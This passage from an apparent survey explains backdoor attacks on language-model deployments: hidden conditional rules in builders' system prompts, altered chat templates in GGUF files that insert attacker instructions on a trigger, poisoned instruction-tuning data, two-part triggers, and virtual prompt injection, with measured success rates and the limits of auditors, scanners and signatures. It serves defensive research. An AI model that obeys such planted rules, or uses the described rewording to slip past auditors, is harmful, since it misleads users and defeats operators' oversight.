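When the restaurant assistant receives a favorable review that mentions Tuesday, the provider's safety policy permits both labels, but the builder's rule permits only "negative", so the allowed set contains one response. If the user asks the model to ignore special rules and judge the food, the correct answer is "positive", which is outside the set. The model therefore discards the user's instruction and answers "negative". A model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will execute the backdoor, because the hierarchy is based on the assumption that whoever occupies a higher position deserves more trust.

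Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the order of priority more strictly. Its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on a test of conflicts between developer and user instructions, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer instructions. They did not test backdoors, and they put adversarial instructions only in the less trusted roles. Still, the scores suggest that the training made the model better at putting the builder's instructions above the user's, but not at putting the provider's above the builder's.

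The ranking can help against a hidden rule that breaks the provider's policy, such as a rule to write malware, because the provider's message outranks the builder's. It also helps when the rule is in a web page or other tool output. It does little against a rule to refuse, mislabel or recommend something, because no safety policy forbids these actions.

Providers differ in how strict they want the ranking to be. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that Anthropic explicitly describes the hierarchy for its Claude models as non-strict, which might give the models more room to disregard a builder who acts against the user. Models can also fail to follow the ranking. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can give a user's request more weight than the system prompt. A user may sometimes override a hidden rule this way, but only because the ranking has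 failed.

### Finding the rule by reading the prompt

Zhang and colleagues propose two defenses. In the first, the platform uses a language model to check whether each sentence of a builder's prompt tries to manipulate the output under certain conditions. They added the word rule to 198 real prompts from the GPT Store, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 caught it every time. The models also flagged 5.8% and 7.7% of the clean prompts, respectively. At the lower rate, a platform with three million assistants would wrongly flag 174,000. When GPT-4 judged each prompt as a whole, it caught only 84.8% of the altered prompts and flagged a quarter of the clean ones.

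Newer auditors are better at detecting plainly worded rules. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 caught all three versions of Zhang and colleagues' backdoor in all five runs and flagged none of the matching clean prompts. Those clean prompts were short research examples, so a real store of custom assistants would be a harder test.

Rewording the rule undoes much of this progress. Chen and colleagues had one model rewrite the rule to sound like a legitimate feature until an auditing model no longer flagged it. Auditors then missed 60% to 100% of the backdoored prompts. Three existing defenses, adapted to inspect instructions, still missed 40% to 80% on GPT-5.4. Unlike Pham and Le's prompts, these contain a condition that a careful person could question.

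### What a user or operator can check

A user who can't see the prompt has weaker options. Zhang and colleagues' second defense adds a sentence to each input telling the model to ignore the special instruction and do only the main task. Against the word rule, this lowered the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 only from 99.8% to 98.5%. Against a meaning rule on text messages, they report that the average rate for the five models other than GPT-4 fell from 98.0% to 61.7%. But their main results show an average of 63% for those models without any defense, on the same dataset, trigger and target, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The test also favored the defender, because the backdoored prompt labeled its rule "Special Instruction" and the defense used the same name.

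Filters that look for out-of-place words can remove some triggers before the text reaches the assistant. One such filter caught between 25% and 97% of the inputs with the nonsense word, depending on the dataset, but it caught at most 22% of those with the syntax trigger and can't detect a trigger that is a topic.

The user can try to make the assistant reveal its instructions. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites an examination of 14,904 custom GPTs in which 92.2% were vulnerable to this, and the review *Prompt Governance?* (2026) also finds consistently high success across methods and models. But the recovered text may be incomplete, and hierarchy training aims, among other things, to prevent extraction. This training protects honest builders' work, but it also makes it harder to audit assistants made by dishonest builders.

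In Chen and colleagues' tests, asking the assistant whether it had a backdoor exposed the plain rules but usually not the reworded ones. Users' own impressions are no more reliable. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), no participant reported discomfort with the chatbot that was best at drawing out personal data. A hidden rule that is inactive most of the time would give users even less to notice.

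An operator has the most control over hidden rules when the builder hands over the prompt. The operator can then read all of it, have a model check it sentence by sentence, and delete any condition the task doesn't need. The operator needs to check the final input that reaches the model, since the chat template can also insert a rule. The check covers only the version examined, and a builder who hosts the assistant can change the instructions later.

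Chen and colleagues suggest testing conditions in pairs, but have not yet tried this. An operator who finds a clause about the word "Tuesday" in a prompt would submit the same reviews with and without that word and see whether the labels change. An operator who can't see the prompt has to guess the conditions, but can still run the same inputs through the underlying model with a short prompt of their own and examine where its outputs differ from the assistant's. This may reveal a topic trigger, since ordinary inputs will include the topic, but it won't find a nonsense word that only the attacker uses. DarkMind, another attack on custom assistants, is harder to test this way because its trigger appears in the model's reasoning, not in the input.

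Inspecting the weights does not reveal a backdoor in the prompt, because the backdoored assistant uses the same weights as clean assistants built on that model. A test has to include the complete prompt. Removing the prompt removes the backdoor, unless the prompt was only the trigger for a rule in the weights.

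## Hidden rules in the chat template shipped with a model

Even when an operator writes the entire system prompt, the chat template can add a hidden rule to the model's input. The template assembles that input, and for most open models it is a program written in Jinja2, a language with loops, conditions and operations on text. It has to be a program because conversations vary in length and may or may not include a system prompt or a list of tools the model can use. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, executes this program every time the application requests a response.

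Suppose the operator of the restaurant application has downloaded a model whose template someone has altered. A customer submits a review that praises the food and mentions going on a Tuesday. The application sends the engine two messages, the operator's system prompt and the review. The template formats them as usual, but it also checks whether the latest user message contains "Tuesday". Because this review does, the template inserts an extra system instruction before the operator's prompt to label the review negative. The model reads the combined text and answers "negative". The application's records contain the prompt, the review and the answer, but not the extra instruction.

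Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the altered template T′ as follows:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message in m contains τ

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T the original template, τ the trigger phrase and π the attacker's instruction. Ordinary code checks for the trigger, so the model doesn't have to detect it or store a rule, and only has to follow a plain instruction in a position where it has been trained to follow instructions. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the text the original template would have produced. Code can easily match a phrase, but a topic or a style is harder to match, which limits the attacker's choice of triggers.

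In *BadTemplate*, the attacker uses the template to add the whole conditional rule to every system prompt, and the model has to check the condition itself. This is the same kind of rule that a dishonest builder types into a custom assistant, and it has the same weaknesses.

### How an altered template reaches an operator

Developers of open models usually publish the weights at full precision. Other people then make quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Most of these copies use the GGUF format, which puts the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template in a single file. An attacker can replace the template in such a file without changing the weights, then upload the result under a new account.

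In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories.

Some users of these files never run the embedded template. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), the post that first disclosed the attack, points out that engines often supply their own templates for standard models. The risk is higher for models that call tools, write out reasoning or process images, because they often need a custom template and an unusual one attracts less suspicion. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks.

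### Eighteen models under two attacks

Fogel's 2025 post demonstrated the attack on one model. A later, larger study with researchers at Fujitsu, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, covered attacks that make models give false answers or output a link chosen by the attacker. The latest version has a new title and adds tests on agents, which are models that act through tools.

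The eighteen models came from seven families and had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. For the first goal, Fogel and colleagues asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: the original or altered template, with or without the trigger. The trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, which an ordinary user might well type. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. For the second goal, the trigger was a request for references. The table gives results for eight models and the average for all eighteen.

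| Model | Correct answers, original template, no trigger | Correct answers, altered template, trigger | Visible link, altered template, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8% | 2.6% | 88% |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.0% | 22.0% | 77% |
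| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8% | 4.4% | 100% |
| All eighteen | 89.6% | 14.8% | 91% |

The wrong answers could be hard to spot. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the original template correctly answered the priesthood. With the altered template and the trigger, it answered medicine. The score only records whether an answer matches the reference, so the evidence that most errors were this plausible comes from sample answers rather than a count.

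Neither the trigger nor the altered template had much effect alone. Accuracy changed by at most 6 points, and by less than 4 points on all but one model. By the definition above, the altered template leaves the input unchanged when the trigger is absent, so any difference in that condition must have another source, such as variation between runs. No model produced the attacker's link in any of the three conditions without an active backdoor.

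The link was harder to plant in disguised forms. The average success rate was 81% when the link had to go in a comment that a web page doesn't display, and 67% when the model had to encode it. The figures for encoded links are probably rough, because all eighteen are multiples of 20%, which is unlikely if each came from 100 independent queries. In a company post about the study, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Fogel (2026) gives a success rate above 90%, which fits only the visible links.

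Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The link rates on the other engines differed from those on llama.cpp by about 4 percentage points on average. The largest gap was 9 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, which produced the link 58% of the time on llama.cpp and 67% on vLLM. Similar results are expected because all four engines execute the same template before the model starts.

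### Agents

In the agent tests, the hidden instruction told the model to carry out an action for the attacker while it worked on the user's task. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, Mistral-8B did so in 61% of triggered cases, GPT-OSS-20B in 69% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without an active backdoor, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. On a second test, Agent Security Bench, Mistral-8B's rate was 83%. GPT-OSS-20B's rate was 33.5%, but that model chose the attacker's tool 17.2% of the time even with the original template, so the backdoor added about 16 percentage points.

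Qwen3-8B's low rate on AgentDojo is hard to interpret. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in about 46% of the failed attacks that reasoning dealt only with the user's task. In another 28%, the model ran out of tokens before it could act. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the low rate is not a safety property. They also gave the other two models, but not Qwen3-8B, instructions with the tool call already filled in, so the comparison between the models is unfair.

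Defenses against prompt injection mostly failed. They mark or filter text from users, web pages and tools, but the template adds its instruction after that stage. One defense lowered the attack success rate against Mistral-8B on Agent Security Bench from 83% to 36%, but it left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

Once the template file is in use, the attacker has little left to do. In a demonstration with a web-browsing agent, the template checked for the labels of a payment form, so the trigger appeared whenever the agent reached a checkout page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal.

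### Obedience as a weakness

Like Zhang and colleagues, Fogel and colleagues argue that models which follow instructions better are easier to exploit. Their comparisons within model families support this better than those between unrelated models. In the Llama family, the rate of visible links rises with size, from 39% at 1 billion parameters to 100% at 70 billion, and triggered accuracy falls from 19.2% to 0.2%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 show the same decline in accuracy. But Fogel and colleagues say that they do not establish a causal relationship. Qwen3-4B is an exception. It always added the link but still answered two-thirds of the questions correctly, so a model's response to a hidden instruction evidently also depends on what the instruction asks for.

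The results in *BadTemplate* support the same conclusion. When a review contained a trigger word, Llama-3.1-70B gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of film reviews but only 35.6% of product reviews, where chance would give 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 92.5% to 99.8% of the same product reviews. The researchers could not alter those three models' templates, so they put the rule in the system prompt. Their results therefore show that the models obey such a rule, but don't show that an attacker could deliver it through a template.

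As a side effect, the permanent rule lowered Mistral-Small's accuracy at detecting spam from 77.3% to 51.8%, close to guessing. In most other cases, the loss was small.

### What Hugging Face's scanners check

To test Hugging Face's defenses, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to the platform and later removed them. Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware, files that run code when loaded, and other dangerous content, using tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, among others. The scans flagged none of the altered files. *BadTemplate* reports the same failure.

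These scanners look for code that attacks the computer, and a backdoored template contains no such code. An earlier flaw, disclosed in 2024, let a malicious template run arbitrary code on the user's machine through one popular library. The fix restricted what templates may do, but templates still have to join pieces of text, so a fully updated engine will still insert the attacker's instruction.

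According to Fogel's 2025 post, the Hugging Face website displayed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and the altered one in another, perhaps the version most people download. A user who checked the template on the website would then see only the clean one.

Pillar reported this to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the issue concerned how its site displays templates and was not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future designs. The maker of LM Studio, a program that runs models locally and loads embedded templates automatically, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. The latest version of the 2026 study reports that neither company has committed to a fix.

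### Templates in circulation

The best evidence on whether anyone uses this attack comes from *Trust at Inference Time*, a study Hodgkinson did for Splunk, which sells the data-analysis software he used. He examined templates on Hugging Face, which listed 156,838 GGUF models in January 2026. He downloaded only the beginning of each file, where the template is, and after removing duplicates had about 50 templates to inspect. None was malicious. Some differed from the templates their repositories displayed, but only in style or for compatibility with other software. Hodgkinson calls the attack plausible but currently unexploited.

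This result makes a widespread attack on popular public files unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a rare one. In April, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the same site, about sixty times as many as Hodgkinson did. Hodgkinson mentions stripping out "structural noise", which may explain the gap, but he doesn't describe the method. If his method merged nearly identical templates, it could have hidden an attack, since the rule in Fogel and colleagues' templates takes fewer than ten lines in a program that may have hundreds. The survey also doesn't cover company repositories or files uploaded since.

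### Remedies

A template is readable text, so an operator can compare it with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a program that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and lists every line that differs. Added lines appear in the list even if the attacker has disguised the rule. The operator has to check the file that will run and needs a trusted original. Legitimate templates also differ from the original, for example when a company adds its own safety instructions, and Fogel and colleagues think the false alarms would make the method impractical at scale. But an operator with one or two models can read the changed lines quickly. Where the developer's template works, the operator can also load it in place of the embedded one.

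Platforms could instead scan for suspicious patterns. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for a template that goes through the messages, checks a user's words for a particular phrase and then adds a system instruction. An attacker can evade this by encoding the phrase or separating the steps. The simpler attack in *BadTemplate* may not match the pattern, because its template adds the same text every time and relies on the model to check for the phrase.

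A language model can read a template for meaning, but the model did poorly in the only published test. GPT-4o judged 40 of *BadTemplate*'s altered templates five times each and called them malicious in 15 of 200 verdicts. It raised no false alarms on clean templates. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer auditors do better on plainly worded rules in system prompts, so this result probably understates what a platform could achieve today.

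Fogel also proposes that developers sign their templates cryptographically. A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are safe. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the developer signs the full-precision weights, while somebody else usually makes the quantized file and can add an equally valid signature to an altered copy.

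Liu and Tsai propose that the person who makes the file declare and sign its ingredients, so that others can rebuild it and compare the result bit for bit. None of the 198 popular GGUF repositories they examined recorded enough information for this, but after working out the missing settings, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories. Even an exact rebuild would not expose an altered template, because the template is one of the ingredients and usually comes from the person who makes the file. Rebuilding with that template produces the same altered file. To catch the change, the developer would have to sign the template itself, and the engine would have to check that signature.

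The allow-list that Fogel recommended in 2025 goes further by letting the engine run only approved templates. It blocks any template altered after approval, however well disguised the change, and reviewing a few thousand distinct templates is feasible. But someone has to review every legitimate update before users can run it, and if the reviewer misses a hidden rule, the engine will keep running the template that contains it.

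## Instructions and system-prompt fields as learned triggers

If a backdoor is stored in a model's weights and triggered by the wording of the prompt, replacing a poisoned system prompt or chat template doesn't remove it. The backdoor activates again whenever somebody uses that wording.

Suppose the developer of the restaurant application trains a model on examples contributed by volunteers, each with an instruction, a review and a label. An attacker takes some of the negative reviews and changes the instruction from "Is this review positive or negative?" to "Give the diner's verdict", without changing the reviews or labels. No positive review has the new instruction, so the model can learn to associate it with the label "negative". The trained model labels reviews normally when given the usual instruction, but labels nearly all of them negative when given the new one. The trigger can also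 be a single system-prompt field, such as the user's location or the current year, which Hubinger and colleagues used in *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

The attacker has to get the wording into the prompt, which someone who only submits reviews can't do. Zhao Shuai, who developed one such attack, points out in Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* that users often adopt public or shared prompt templates. As with ICLAttack, though, the operator would notice if every review came with the new wording.

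### Poisoning only the instructions

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, tested this kind of attack on four tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment, detecting hate speech, recognizing emotions in tweets, and sorting questions by type. They altered as little as 1% of the training examples and kept every label correct. For their most successful version, they showed ChatGPT six examples with reversed labels and asked it to write the instruction that would most plausibly lead to those labels. In other versions, they rephrased the original instruction, replaced it with an irrelevant sentence, or inserted odd words.

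For comparison, they put similar triggers in the text to be classified. The table gives average attack success rates over the four tasks for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google.

| Trigger | In the text | Inserted in the instruction | In place of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 17.1% | 22.8% | not tested |
| A fixed sentence | 21.2% | 35.6% | 65.6% |
| Biblical style | 17.3% | not tested | 88.1% |
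| Unusual sentence structure | 45.9% | not tested | 85.8% |
| Instruction by ChatGPT | not tested | not tested | 95.4% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the data. The results for the fixed sentence point to another cause: without a task description, the model has little besides the trigger to rely on. Moving the sentence from the text to the instruction added 14 percentage points, and deleting the rest of the instruction added another 30.

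The 95.4% figure may overstate the backdoor's effect. An instruction derived from reversed labels may itself be a request for the wrong answer, so a model without a backdoor could also give that answer. The comparison includes no unpoisoned model. This is less of a concern for the biblical and unusual-structure versions, because they rephrase the original instruction.

The attack also worked when the target behavior was to output a fixed text. LLaMA2-7B produced the researchers' chosen strings, including almost random sequences of characters, in 93% to 96% of triggered cases.

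### Transfer to other tasks and further training

An attacker can reuse the same instruction on different datasets because it doesn't depend on any particular text. Xu and colleagues poisoned their other three datasets with the instruction written for film reviews, and on all three it worked better than the best trigger inserted in the text. On the question-sorting task, for example, the model learned to answer "Abbreviation" when given the film-review instruction.

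They also tested the poisoned models on 15 datasets they had not poisoned, with tasks such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. A model that had learned to answer "Yes" to the trigger instruction could give the same answer on these tasks. Success rates were high, but every appearance of the original target label counted as a success, whatever the input, so some of the successes on yes-or-no tasks may have been correct answers.

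Further training did little to remove the backdoor. Xu and colleagues trained each of four poisoned models on each of the other three datasets, and the attack still succeeded between 74% and 100% of the time. The largest drop was from 99.3% to 78.9%. Ordinary examples from other tasks don't contain the trigger instruction, so training on them doesn't correct the model's response to it.

A filter that deletes improbable words lowered the attack success rate of trigger instructions written by ChatGPT by at most 3.5 percentage points, because the instructions read like normal text. Retraining the model on randomly labeled data lowered the success rate more but damaged the model's ordinary performance.

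The chat version of LLaMA2-70B, which Meta had trained on human preferences, was harder to poison than the base version. The attack's success rate on film reviews was 76.3%, compared with 96.5% for the base model, and on hate speech it was 45.6%, compared with 83.3%. Putting two correct demonstrations per label in the prompt lowered the chat model's rates to 42.2% and 28.5%. But theChat model was poisoned after its preference training, so these results don't show that preference training would remove a backdoor already in a model.

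### ProAttack

*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar method called ProAttack. The attacker gives one prompt wording to some training examples from the target class and a different wording to all the others, leaving the texts and their correct labels unchanged. ICLAttack's change of wording works on the same principle, but ProAttack stores the association in the model's weights.

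With the full training sets, ProAttack succeeded against BERT at least 99% of the time on film reviews, offensive posts and news topics. The smaller of the two BERT versions tested stayed within 0.3 points of its normal accuracy.

The attack also worked with very little data. Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-1.3B on 32 film reviews, 16 per class, and poisoning six of them (19%) gave a success rate of 96.2%. The attack was less well hidden than in the larger experiment, because the model's accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 82.9% for a model trained without poisoning.

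Defenses that alter the input had mixed results. Rewriting each input with a particular sentence structure lowered the attack's success rate against the smaller BERT on film reviews from 100% to 41.2%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91.7% to 75.5%. On offensive posts, the attack still succeeded 98.9% of the time under the same defense.

### Training only a small update

A later study by the same group, which Help Net Security covered in March 2026, found that ProAttack is much weaker when developers train only a small number of parameters. Many use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

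W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and B and A have rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Training only B and A substantially lowered ProAttack's success rates on several datasets with little loss of accuracy, and other methods that train few parameters had similar effects.

*Breaking PEFT Limitations* (2024) argues that a small update is unlikely to teach a model to respond to a trigger when the training labels are correct, because the model can predict those labels from the text alone. The paper proposes an attack that gets around this by transferring the backdoor from a weaker model to a stronger one.

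The protection also weakens at higher ranks, where attack success rates rise again, and Zhao Shuai says the right rank depends on the task. Xu and colleagues used LoRA when they poisoned LLaMA2, and they kept every label correct. Their 96.5% attack success rate on film reviews shows that a small update can sometimes learn an instruction trigger. Attacks that change the answers are easier to learn because the trigger then helps predict the changed answers.

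LoRA may preserve a backdoor already in a downloaded model. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports a case where the attack still succeeded 80.0% of the time after full training and 99.8% after LoRA. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) also finds attack success rates near 100% in most of its tests.

### Triggers in two parts

A single trigger word may appear in ordinary use and activate the backdoor by accident. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reduce this risk by putting one trigger word in the instruction and another in the user's text, so that the backdoor activates only when both are present. If each word appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear in 0.01%.

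Let a = 1 when the instruction contains its word, and b = 1 when the text contains the other. The attacker wants g = a AND b. Clean examples with neither word and poisoned examples with both are not enough to teach this, because three simpler rules fit them equally well:

| Word in instruction | Word in text | Rule "a" | Rule "b" | Rule "a OR b" | Rule "a AND b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | off | off | off | off |
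| yes | yes | on | on | on | on |
| yes | no | on | off | on | off |
| no | yes | off | on | on | off |

The rules give different results only in the last two rows, so the attacker has to add negative examples, which contain only one of the words and have a normal answer. A trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, so a two-part trigger requires two kinds of negative example and a five-part trigger requires 30.

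Two kinds of negative examples were not enough in practice, because the models also activated the backdoor when both words were in the instruction or both were in the text. This suggests that the position of the words had little effect. Huang and colleagues added negative examples for these two cases and for swapped words, making five kinds. Each kind was as numerous as the triggered examples, so their "3%" poisoning rate involves altered examples equal to 18% of the original training set.

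The next table shows the results for recognizing emotions in short messages with three sizes of LLaMA. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the highest false activation rate in seven tests with incomplete or misplaced triggers.

| Triggered examples, as share of training set | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.5%, 3.0% | 15.9%, 2.5% | 16.1%, 1.8% |
| 1% | 28.1%, 16.7% | 70.0%, 24.4% | 50.8%, 39.4% |
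| 3% | 100%, 2.1% | 89.9%, 3.6% | 96.5%, 2.9% |
| 5% | 98.3%, 0.7% | 100%, 1.5% | 50.3%, 0.9% |
| 10% | 99.9%, 1.7% | 98.2%, 2.7% | 100%, 1.2% |

At 1%, LLaMA-30B had partly learned rule "b". It gave the attacker's label to 39.4% of inputs with only the text word, but to 0.6% of those with only the instruction word. More examples of both kinds reduced false activation to about the level of an unpoisoned model.

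Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more poisoned examples, but the evidence is mixed. LLaMA-30B did better than LLaMA-13B at a 3% poisoning rate, then dropped to 50.3% at a 5% rate. In contrast, Xu and colleagues found that the two largest versions of FLAN-T5 were usually the easiest to poison.

The method also worked on open-ended requests, where the backdoor was meant to make the model end its response with a malicious link. When 10% of the examples contained the trigger, the success rate was close to 100%. In tests with images, the two parts of the trigger were a word in the instruction and a red patch on the picture. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but in some tests the word alone activated it more than 60% of the time.

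A two-part trigger, with one token in the instruction and another in the text, can restrict an attack to one product. Huang and colleagues suggest using a voice assistant's name as the instruction word, so that the model misbehaves only inside that assistant. A two-part trigger also makes testing harder, because an auditor would have 2.5 billion possible pairs to check with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The filter for improbable words found 12.1% of the triggers in the text and none of those in the instruction.

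Later attacks use the same logic with different trigger parts. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the trigger is one to five ordinary words from the user's field, which must all appear, in any order. Wen and colleagues also tested a version of their length trigger that needs a second key. Other attacks spread the parts over several conversation turns.

### Canceling a restriction in the system prompt

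Companies often use a system prompt to restrict an assistant to one subject. A clinic's assistant, for example, should answer health questions but decline mathematics problems. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIP, an attack by Yan and colleagues that makes a model drop this restriction when four nonsense words appear in a certain order.

SHIP uses 10,000 training examples. In 2,000 of them, an off-topic request contains the full trigger and gets a helpful answer. Another 2,000 contain only part of the trigger and end in a refusal. The remaining 6,000 have no trigger: 3,000 are on-topic requests with answers, and 3,000 are off-topic requests with refusals. The partial-trigger examples, like those of Huang and colleagues, are meant to keep the model from reacting to just one word of the trigger.

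Anyone who knows the four words can use the assistant for unrelated work at the company's expense. Firmer wording in the system prompt may not help, because the model has learned to ignore the restriction rather than to exploit a gap in how it is written.

Shen and colleagues tried to recover triggers from poisoned models by having each model generate possible triggers and rewarding it for those that produced the target behavior. On SHIP and four other backdoors, the overlap between the generated and real triggers rose from almost zero to between 0.54 and 1, where 1 is an exact match. The method requires the defender to know what the backdoor makes the model do.

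### Choosing which instruction the model obeys

Hierarchy training teaches a model to follow the user rather than a conflicting instruction in a web page. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, train in a trigger that reverses this choice. If s is the user's instruction and s′ is the one in the web page, then:

M(x) = response to s′, if s′ has the trigger on both sides

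M(x) = response to s, otherwise

The attacker doesn't have to decide in advance what the model should do, because that depends on the instruction s′. The poisoned training examples can therefore be harmless. Each contains two ordinary instructions, one enclosed in triggers, and a correct response to the enclosed one. Chen and colleagues repeat the other instruction at the end so that the model also learns to ignore anything after the enclosed instruction.

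They poisoned 2% of 100,000 training examples for three open models, then applied two defenses based on the instruction hierarchy. The stronger defense, SecAlign, trains a model to prefer the response to the user's instruction over the response to the injected one. The table compares the backdoor with the most successful of five ordinary prompt injections on models trained with SecAlign. The injected instruction was to provide a phishing link in one test and, in the other, to reveal a password that the system prompt said to keep secret.

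| Model | Link, ordinary injection | Link, backdoor | Password, ordinary injection | Password, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.4% | 97.8% | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 97.8% | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 98.2% | 11.5% | 59.1% |

The defense stopped ordinary injections of the link but had almost no effect on the backdoor, probably because its training examples never contained the trigger. The backdoor made less difference in the password results. On Mistral-7B, it added only about 8 points to what an ordinary injection achieved. SecAlign also cut the backdoor's success rate on that model from 100% to 50% when the injected instruction asked for an advertisement.

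The backdoor doesn't necessarily override a model's other training. In one example per model, Qwen2-7B carried out a harmful request placed between triggers, while Llama3-8B refused. Victims may also notice the attack easily, because the backdoored models answered the user's original question less than 1% of the time.

Lowering the poisoning rate to 0.5% made no significant difference on Qwen2-7B. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, the success rate for phishing links fell to about 70%, and StruQ, the weaker hierarchy defense, reduced it further to about 7%. Removing most of the poisoned examples can therefore make the remaining backdoor much easier to suppress.

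Those examples are difficult to find automatically. Filters for improbable text failed because the repeated instruction makes a poisoned example more predictable than a clean one. A person reading the data might do better, since each poisoned example contains the same instruction twice and no response to it.

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair the trained models by replacing some of their weights with those of the clean original, then training them on clean data. For Llama3-8B, this lowered the attacks' success rate to 0% for phishing links and 50.2% for advertisements. For Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, the advertisement attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

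## Virtual prompt injection, a hidden instruction trained into the weights

An instruction trigger works only if somebody puts the attacker's wording into the prompt. Virtual prompt injection, another backdoor in the weights, is triggered by the subject a user asks about, and the attacker's instruction doesn't appear in the input. Suppose a city guide runs a chat assistant, and an attacker wants it to make a restaurant called Rosa's sound worse. When a user asks whether Rosa's would suit a family dinner, the model answers as if the question ended with "be slightly less favorable about Rosa's". That instruction isn't in the user's message, the system prompt, or the chat template. When users ask about other restaurants, the model answers normally.

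Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, call the missing sentence a virtual prompt. The attacker chooses this prompt, p, and a trigger scenario, Xₜ, which is the set of all requests that share some feature, such as discussing Rosa's. The backdoored model M then behaves as follows:

M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x belongs to Xₜ

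M(x) = response to x, otherwise

The symbol ⊕ means that one text follows the other. The attacker can choose any target behavior that an instruction can describe and doesn't have to specify the exact output.

Yan and colleagues say their attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning" because the trigger is the core of the user's request, and that they use the word "backdoor" loosely. The attack is still a backdoor under the broader definition of a trigger, which includes a request's topic.

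Ordinary users trigger this backdoor, and the attacker doesn't need access to their conversations. The attacker could also be the model's own developer. Yan and colleagues point out that such a developer would prefer a virtual prompt to a written system prompt, which users can extract and reviewers can find in logs.

### Training on answers whose prompt is missing

To plant the backdoor, the attacker collects requests that fit the scenario and has a capable language model, the teacher, answer them with the virtual prompt attached. The attacker then deletes the prompt and pairs each answer with the original request. If a developer uses these pairs for instruction tuning, the new model learns to give similar answers to similar requests. No pair contains the virtual prompt or describes the scenario, so the model learns the prompt's effect from the answers.

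Developers use almost the same procedure for honest purposes, under the name context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it as a way to keep the effect of a long prompt without giving up space in the model's input. For a fixed prompt C, training lowers

D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, which is given the prompt, and p_θ is the model in training, which isn't. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities for a text X differ. If it reached zero, the trained model would behave without the prompt exactly as the original does with it. In practice, the people who talked to the distilled model noticed a small loss of quality.

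Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, used context distillation to train task instructions and worked examples into a model, and found that new instructions could overwrite old ones. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the model being trained writes its own responses without the prompt, and training moves its probabilities toward those of a teacher that has the prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) names safety prompts as prime candidates for training into the weights, since they otherwise have to stay in the input whenever the model is used.

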